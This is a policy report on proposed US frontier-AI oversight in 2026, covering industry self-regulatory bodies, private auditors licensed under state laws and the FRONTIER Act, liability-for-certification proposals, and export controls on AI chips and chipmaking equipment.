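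For models with published weights, the supervisor would keep a public register of versions that had passed its tests. A company that deployed one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or added dangerous capabilities. Taxpayers would pay for the first test, and whoever submitted a model that failed would pay for a retest.

Thomas admits that determined individuals could still reach foreign models, but he expects the ban to work better for businesses, which account for most of the use. That seems plausible, because a bank that rents computing power under a contract is easier to supervise than a student with a downloaded file. Hess (2026) reports in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the administration was considering a blunter measure in August, a ban on Chinese open models, and that Nvidia and other companies objected.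 Google hopes that countries will eventually accept one another's approvals.

### The proposals by December 2026

None of the proposed bodies existed in early December 2026, and Congress had passed no law to create one. The plan linked to Bessent came closest to official adoption. In July, it was with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. A draft executive order for a self-regulatory body then circulated within the administration but had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, the Hindustan Times cited unnamed sources who said that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk had spoken to Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator, apparently this one. In July, Musk had praised a similar proposal by Hassabis.

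Hassabis had wanted the industry body he proposed to start work before the end of the year. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remained chair of Google DeepMind and said he would spend more time on policy. Part of what he and Google proposed survives in the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but without the federal oversight. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' joint work on 15 September.

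Thomas's design remains a proposal. He had suggested an interim route that needs no new statute. The president would use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the resulting standards. The White House Accord includes neither the exemption nor the purchasing condition.

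The idea could still return. On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton is considering compulsory reports of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. But the main bills in Congress in early December would create a direct regulator.

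### Why the electricity regulator cannot bind suppliers

A self-regulatory body with statutory powers can discipline only the companies that the statute puts under it. For example, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the American electricity grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Its standards bind the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, but not the manufacturers that supply them with equipment and software.

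In Order No. 829 of July 2016, FERC told NERC to write a standard on cybersecurity risks in the supply chain. Hackers who tamper with a vendor's software can reach many utilities at once, and the existing standards did not adequately address that risk. The order listed four objectives: checking that software is genuine and unaltered, controlling vendors' remote access to grid systems, considering security when planning new systems, and managing security risks in procurement. FERC said the standard should impose obligations only on the grid companies, not directly on their suppliers.

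NERC responded with the standard CIP-013, which FERC approved in Order No. 850 of October 2018. It requires a grid company to have a plan for assessing the risks of a purchase, and to cover specific points in its purchasing process, such as how a vendor will report security incidents and disclose known weaknesses in its products. But the standard expressly excludes the terms of the contract and the vendor's adherence to them. If a software vendor promises to report a break-in and fails to do so, NERC cannot fine the vendor. The grid company can sue for breach of contract, or switch to another vendor if one sells a suitable product.

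CIP-013 also casts doubt on the claim that self-regulation is fast. Grid companies did not have to comply until October 2020, more than four years after FERC's order, partly because the deadline was pushed back three months during the pandemic. Letting industry write the rules does not by itself guarantee speed, though an AI body with a dozen members might work faster than NERC does with a whole continent's grid operators.

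An AI body modelled on NERC could order OpenAI to ask its chip supplier about security flaws, but it could not order Nvidia to answer or give instructions to TSMC or ASML. A developer would also have less bargaining power than many utilities, because the AI supply chain has so few firms at its most important steps. Thomas's levy and his ban on uncertified foreign models would apply to cloud companies that are not members, but only because Congress would impose those duties by law. Customer checks would likewise bind non-member cloud providers only if Congress required them.

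### Constitutional limits on private power

Congress could write a broader statute, but American courts limit how much government power it can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with representatives of the miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry, so that producers who disagreed had to obey their competitors. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed minimum prices and a government commission set them.

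These cases are the basis of the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may help regulate others as long as it remains subordinate to a public authority that has the final say. Courts disagree about how much control the public authority must have, most sharply in cases about horse racing.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in charge of rules on doping and track safety. In 2022, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the Act unconstitutional because the FTC could not rewrite the authority's rules and could reject them only if they were inconsistent with the Act. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite the rules. In 2024, the court accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but objected to the enforcement arrangement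 because the authority could investigate, charge and punish people before the FTC reviewed the case. Appeals courts for the Sixth and Eighth Circuits rejected similar challenges.

The Supreme Court set aside all three appeals rulings in June 2025 and told the courts to reconsider them. It had just decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the responsible agency kept control of the decisions. The Fifth Circuit's 2024 ruling is therefore no longer binding, although its reasoning still shows where opponents would attack an AI body. In August 2026, Frazier still counted the horse-racing litigation among the warnings for Congress.

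FINRA has faced a legal challenge from Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm it tried to expel through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling concerned only expulsion, so FINRA could still fine members and examine their records. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner.

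An AI body would probably have to follow the same pattern. If it could keep a developer off the market, the government would need to review that decision before it took effect. Such a review would be awkward in an emergency, when a dangerous model might have to go offline within hours. Thomas's July design partly avoids this problem because it leaves heavy fines and the suspension of released models mainly to the supervisor. The private body would handle examinations and milder sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model. It could also write rules, but they would need the supervisor's approval to take effect.

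Frazier argues, however, that each safeguard the courts demand adds some of the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. He would split the work among several private evaluation bodies, each overseen by an agency that already has expertise in its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum standards. Only government agencies could compel disclosure or block a model, unless an agency promptly reviewed a private body's decision to do so before it took effect.

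Frazier's division fits the legal doctrine well but general-purpose models less well. A single frontier model can write malicious software and also answer questions about viruses, so its developer might have to satisfy several bodies before one release. Frazier also warns that companies might shop around for the most lenient body.

### The capture objection

Critics fear that an industry-funded regulator would serve the companies it regulates. Such capture can make the rules too weak or needlessly expensive for new competitors. Sacks means the second danger when he calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks argues that large developers can afford fixed compliance costs, while the many companies that adapt small models cannot.

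Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that issued securities also paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to rate them generously. Even a board with a majority of public members can drift towards the industry as those members' interests change. FINRA's predecessor faced a scandal in 1994, when researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

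The problem could be worse in AI because the body would have perhaps a dozen members, all rich and politically influential, instead of FINRA's thousands. Thomas replies that a small number of large companies is easier for the public and the supervisor to watch. That is true of open misconduct, but scrutiny helps less if the members quietly agree on a test they can all pass.

The proposal's main protection is its board. Members would elect the industry governors together, so that no company had a guaranteed seat, and independent governors would outnumber them. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of each group. The supervisor could veto candidates but not choose them. This should keep out both company loyalists and people whom the industry would ignore. But FINRA's definition of independence excludes anyone with a material business relationship with a member. If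 Google, Amazon and Microsoft were members, it could be hard to find enough AI experts who qualified.

The supervisor provides a second protection. Thomas expects an industry body to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a given subject, but it cannot write the standard itself if NERC's proposal is poor. The SEC can change the rules of the bodies it oversees. Thomas would combine the two powers, so that the supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the body failed to produce one. The supervisor could also prosecute members directly and penalise the body for neglecting its duties. A company that disliked strict rules would then have reason to prefer the body's version to the government's.

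This threat works only if the supervisor is willing and able to use it. Thomas reads the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* to mean that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the private board, whose members only the board could remove, to protect AI policy from sudden political changes. But the courts require the supervisor to control the body, and the president controls the supervisor. A hostile administration could refuse to approve new rules, and a passive one could leave weak rules in place. Thomas's requirements for public comment, stated reasons and judicial review would make interference slower and more visible but could not force an unwilling supervisor to be strict.

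Nguyen and colleagues would go further and let only funders outside the industry pay for defining what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent research organisations would carry out the evaluations. Developers would make a single commitment of several years to both funding and access, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. At present, evaluators test models at the developer's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time.

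Thomas points out that training a frontier model already takes billions of dollars, so compliance would add little to newcomers' costs. This answers Sacks for frontier developers, but it is less convincing for small firms that deploy foreign models with published weights, because they would have to use registered versions and vouch for their own changes. The Washington Examiner article suggests another safeguard, which is that a compulsory system would expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

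### The case for a direct regulator

A government agency would avoid the constitutional problem of giving power to a private body. It could compel disclosure, impose penalties and block a release in its own name, although companies could still challenge its decisions in court. Thomas concedes that, in theory, Congress could also give an agency every advantage of a self-regulatory body: high salaries, industry funding, faster rulemaking and committees of industry experts. But he objects that Congress does not do this in practice, while it has repeatedly created private bodies with these features.

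A regulator does not have to be private to be funded by its industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and can pay its staff more than the normal civil service scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Salaries of $1 million and exemptions from the usual procedures would be much harder to get through Congress for a government agency, so Thomas's argument is stronger on those points.

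In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) objects to a regulator that the White House would control and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing. But the government would also retain considerable control over a self-regulatory body powerful enough to keep companies off the market. A private board could make political interference harder, but it would also give the industry a formal role in decisions about its own products.

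By December 2026, the debate in Congress had moved towards direct regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before each release. The other two are a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. None would override stronger state laws.

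Amodei, whose company is helping to prepare the private standards authority, has also asked for the government to have the power to block training runs and releases. On 30 November, he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

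## Private auditors licensed by law

A government can set the requirements and penalties itself and leave only the checking to private firms. The United States does this with company accounts. Federal law requires companies with publicly traded shares to hire independent accountants to audit their books every year, and the SEC can sue a company that publishes false figures. The accountants report what they find, but unlike FINRA, they cannot fine the companies. Ship surveyors have a similar role.

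For AI, this division avoids much of the constitutional problem with private power, because the auditor gives an opinion and a public official decides what to do about it. The government also does not have to employ all the specialists. The main drawback, as in accounting, is that the auditor is paid by the company it examines. By December 2026, California and Illinois had each enacted part of such a system, and a bill in Congress would create a complete one.

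### The state laws and the federal bill

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show their qualifications, their independence and the tests they propose to use. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire such an auditor. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary in a press release and says the law takes effect on 1 January.

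From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered firms to audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars a firm from auditing a system it helped to design. The firm also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. But registration is much weaker than a licence. An auditor describes its methods and pays a fee, but the law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence before registering it.

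California already makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not make them hire anyone to check. Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year from 2028.

The federal bill, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and license some of the auditors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

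| Law or bill | Duty on developers | Rules for auditors | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | None | Optional designation by the state | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405, California | None | Compulsory registration, independence rules | From January 2029 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual audit | Independent third party | From 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (July), large developers | Annual audit of compliance with their own framework | Proven competence, no financial interest in the developer | Not law |
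| FRONTIER Act (July), very large developers | The annual audit, plus an assessment of whether their safeguards are adequate, at least every six months | Federal licence for the assessor | Not law |

None of these audit duties was in force in December 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a company counts as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" if they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible with less compute, only Congress could extend the law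 to it.

### One assessment from start to finish

If the July version of the FRONTIER Act became law, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for licensing the private auditors who assess very large developers. An earlier draft gave the licensing to CAISI and drew complaints from industry about an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

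A firm seeking a licence would submit a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it would use and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary could license the firm only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. This resembles the "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019, in which governments set the goal and license private firms that compete to find the best way of checking whether it is met.

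The developer would then choose and pay a licensed firm. The assessor could demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, such as confidentiality requirements, but the assessor would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. The assessment would cover both released models and those the developer used only internally.

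The assessor would have to judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help from the model with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control over the model. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Under this test, a model that speeds up the search for new medicines could pass at a level of risk at which a model for writing advertisements would fail. The assessor would have to estimate both the benefits and the remaining risk, with little data on either.

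The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was addressing the recommended corrections, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the government its response with the assessor's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy.

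A developer that refused access, failed to respond or misled the government in its response could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The same maximum would apply to a developer that broke its own safety framework, a breach the annual audit is meant to detect. But the bill sets no penalty for a developer that responds on time and then declines to make a recommended correction. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

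If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The assessor could not suspend the model, but the Secretary could, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days on a full one. Violating a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

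Assessors would face less legal risk. The bill sets no fine for an assessor that misleads the government, and it gives licensed assessors immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity could persuade cautious firms to enter the market, since a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt them. But a merely careless assessor would risk little more than losing its licence.

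The licence rules do give the assessor a reason to be frank. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored.

### The effect on the laws of US states

The July bill would stop US states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's transparency law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place. AB 1405 has a better chance of surviving because its duties fall on auditors.

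The clause is less clear than the summary suggests. A US state could argue that an obligation it enacted before the federal law is not "new", although the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations. The clause would not affect general laws that do not target AI developers, laws protecting children, or rules for a state's own use of AI. States would lose the power to write audit rules, but their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers for the federal penalties.

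The sponsors want to spare developers a patchwork of rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That would help a company that otherwise had to prepare a separate audit for each of several states. But if a future Under Secretary licensed lenient assessors, no US state could require a stricter audit.

To reduce duplication, Illinois can recognise federal requirements that are equivalent to or stricter than its own. A developer can then choose to follow them instead of the Illinois rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. A developer that makes this choice and then breaks the federal rules also violates Illinois law. California and New York have similar provisions, but only for incident reports, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains.

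The sponsors' position appears to have changed since July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford note that the revised FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November 2026, would leave stronger state laws in place. If Congress passed such a law, developers could face both federal and Illinois requirements, and the Illinois provision could let one audit satisfy both.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that chose to meet them. Certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation for harm) when customers misused their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud a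 pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the developer.

Ball argues that courts are poorly suited to developing technical standards. Judges and juries decide after the harm has happened, one case at a time, and different courts may reach different results. Private bodies could revise their standards as the technology changed, and developers would have a reason to accept strict ones without a government agency dictating the details. The government would supervise the private bodies and could withdraw their licences.

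One objection is that protecting certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse removes a penalty for carelessness. People harmed by the misuse could lose their claim against the only party able to pay, even if the developer had been careless in a way the certifier missed. This matters most for moderate harms, since the threat of lawsuits does little to prevent catastrophes.

The reward may also be too small. It is often hard to show that a developer is legally responsible for what a customer did, so a developer that expects to win such cases has little reason to submit to inspections. Reckless developers can stay out of the scheme, and those that join could shop around for the most lenient certifier. The government would have to notice this and withdraw the certifier's licence, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

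California considered a similar bargain and dropped it. Under early versions of SB 813, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This presumption was weaker than Ball's protection, but it covered more than misuse by customers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also offers legal protection, but to assessors rather than developers.

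### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

AB 1405 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose and pay its auditor, under conditions meant to limit the conflict of interest. SB 813 and the federal bill's rules for annual audits forbid payments that depend on the result. But even without such payments, an auditor can have a reason to please a client, because the client decides whether to hire it again.

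A randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, measured the effect of changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules assigned auditors to plants at random, rather than letting plants choose them, and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

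Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

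The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour where a public authority was likely to act on them. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the company it audited, which makes a similar effect less likely.

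The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show exactly how much each contributed. The FRONTIER Act includes measures similar to some of them. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated measurements, and auditors would have a reason to be accurate because they could lose their licences. But the bill does not assign auditors at random or pay them from a central fund. Congress could add a fund fairly easily, since the bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

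The White House Accord sets no standard for its external auditors, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different degrees of rigour, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the Gujarat results support her concern.

### Few qualified firms and no agreed test

Random assignment works best with many auditors and many companies, and frontier AI has few of either. If seven developers counted as very large, they would need at least 14 assessment reports a year between them. An assessor with two such clients could lose half its income by offending one. Experts independent of the industry are also scarce.

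Auditors may also hope to work for a developer later. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, so they could start negotiating the day after it ends. A longer ban would protect independence better but might discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming auditors.

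Registration costs could keep small firms out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a serious one for a small research group specialising in biological risks.

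The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of assessors by delaying the duty to hire one. Very large developers would have a year to do so after the Under Secretary first licensed an assessor with room for a client. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed firms.

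Even a well-staffed, independent auditor needs a standard to test against. Accountants have detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue, and the auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant. Frontier AI has no comparable standard for how much testing is enough or how reliable a safeguard has to be. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of inconsistent quality. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied in effect that registered auditors could build public confidence in AI, as financial auditors do in business.

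The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by using the developer's own safety framework as the standard. This makes the auditor's task manageable, but a vague framework is easier to satisfy than a precise one. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would therefore have to rule out empty commitments. When assessing very large developers, each licensed firm would apply its own approved methods. Several firms might discover more than a single official test would, but their results would be hard to compare.

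Some standards are emerging from the market. Desai reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, to combine an established audit of security controls with quarterly technical tests. A certificate based on these checks can help a bank decide whether to trust an AI customer-service agent. Judging whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon takes different expertise, and sometimes access to classified information that a private firm can get only from the government.

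## Export law for chips and chipmaking equipment

The United States already enforces compulsory export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS list goods, require licences to export them, and penalise anyone who ships them without one. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first applied this system to AI chips as a class in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The controls were meant to slow China's military modernisation, and they do not require a licensed buyer to train models safely. But they are the largest existing attempt to enforce any rule on AI hardware.

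### How a chip comes under control

Each item on the US control list has a classification number. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. Entry 4A090 covers computers and components that contain controlled AI chips, so a chip is still controlled after it is installed in a server. Exporters normally classify their own products and are responsible for mistakes.

The main test for a chip is its total processing performance, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

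TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, and it is included so that speeds at different levels of precision can be compared. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second, counted this way, on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

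Nvidia's H100 has 528 specialised units called tensor cores. Each performs 1,024 operations per clock tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, according to *peak FLOPS*, a technical reference page. This gives about 989 trillion operations per second. The figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so it includes the factor of 2:

TPP of the H100 = 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

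Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the formula ignores it.

A buyer could try to get around a limit on TPP by using many small chips instead of a few large ones. The rule therefore also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

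| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres escape these limits if their TPP is below 4,800.

Exporters can use precise thresholds to see what they may sell, and designers can use them to build chips that fall just outside the controls. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, so it falls just outside both b.1 and b.2. Yet it is 20% faster than the far more powerful H100 at inference (running a trained model), according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours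 strict controls. Inference depends heavily on how fast the memory can supply data to the processor, which TPP does not measure.

### Destinations, buyers and goods made abroad

A listed chip's destination and recipient determine whether it needs a licence. In January 2025, under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls on the fastest chips to the whole world and added controls on the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind this "AI diffusion" rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The older controls concentrate on China, Russia and other countries that the US government considers a risk. They also cover companies with headquarters in China, wherever those companies take delivery.

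The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations, including Huawei and SMIC. An exporter needs a licence to send them American goods, often including goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, and six other firms in Southeast Asia, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

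The foreign direct product rule applies US export law to certain goods made abroad if their makers used American technology or software, or a factory with American equipment. Without it, the law would cover only goods leaving the United States and would miss most AI chips, which come from Taiwan. Suppose a Chinese company designs a fast AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The chip never enters the United States, but TSMC makes it on machines from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. If the chip meets the thresholds in 3A090, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it to China. Every leading foundry depends on American machines, so the rule reaches almost any advanced AI chip. This dependence also makes Washington's threat to enforce the rule credible, because a foundry that ignored it could lose access to new machines and spare parts.

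### The licence decision and the change of January 2026

BIS decides on license applications together with other departments, including Defense and State. It applies a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review, depending on the product and the destination. It used to presume denial for advanced AI chips bound for China.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews exports to China and Macau case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 uses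 the same processor as the H100 with better memory, according to IFP, so it has the same TPP of about 15,830. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the new limit. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are well above the limit and still face a presumption of denial.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs in parallel on chips at the same performance thresholds. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the new rule requires testing in the United States before a chip goes to China. A chip from Taiwan therefore has to enter the country first, and the government can charge a tariff when it does.

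The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. The combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it sends to China cannot exceed half the combined TPP of the same product it has shipped to American customers. It must rule out military users, describe the buyer's security and know-your-customer checks, and list certain foreign customers who would use the chips remotely.

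By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly a million H100s at the end of 2025, so delivering all the approved chips could have nearly doubled their computing power. But none had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

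### Machines, memory and foundries

Restricting chip sales would achieve less if Chinese foundries could make equally good chips, so the controls also cover earlier stages of the supply chain. The October 2022 rule restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping to develop or produce certain advanced chips in China, which kept American engineers from servicing the machines already there.

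The United States depends on the Dutch government to restrict exports of lithography machines. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese chipmakers then turned to deep ultraviolet machines, buying more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 of these machines are thought to be running in China, where Huawei's suppliers use them to make its Ascend AI chips. The Netherlands now requires licences for some deep ultraviolet models too. Japan, home to Tokyo Electron and Nikon, began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

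Washington could claim authority over many of these machines through the foreign direct product rule. ASML's EUV light sources, for example, come from its subsidiary in San Diego. But when BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Enforcement would also depend on foreign governments, because American agents cannot search ASML's offices in Veldhoven or open a crate at a Japanese port without the local government's consent.

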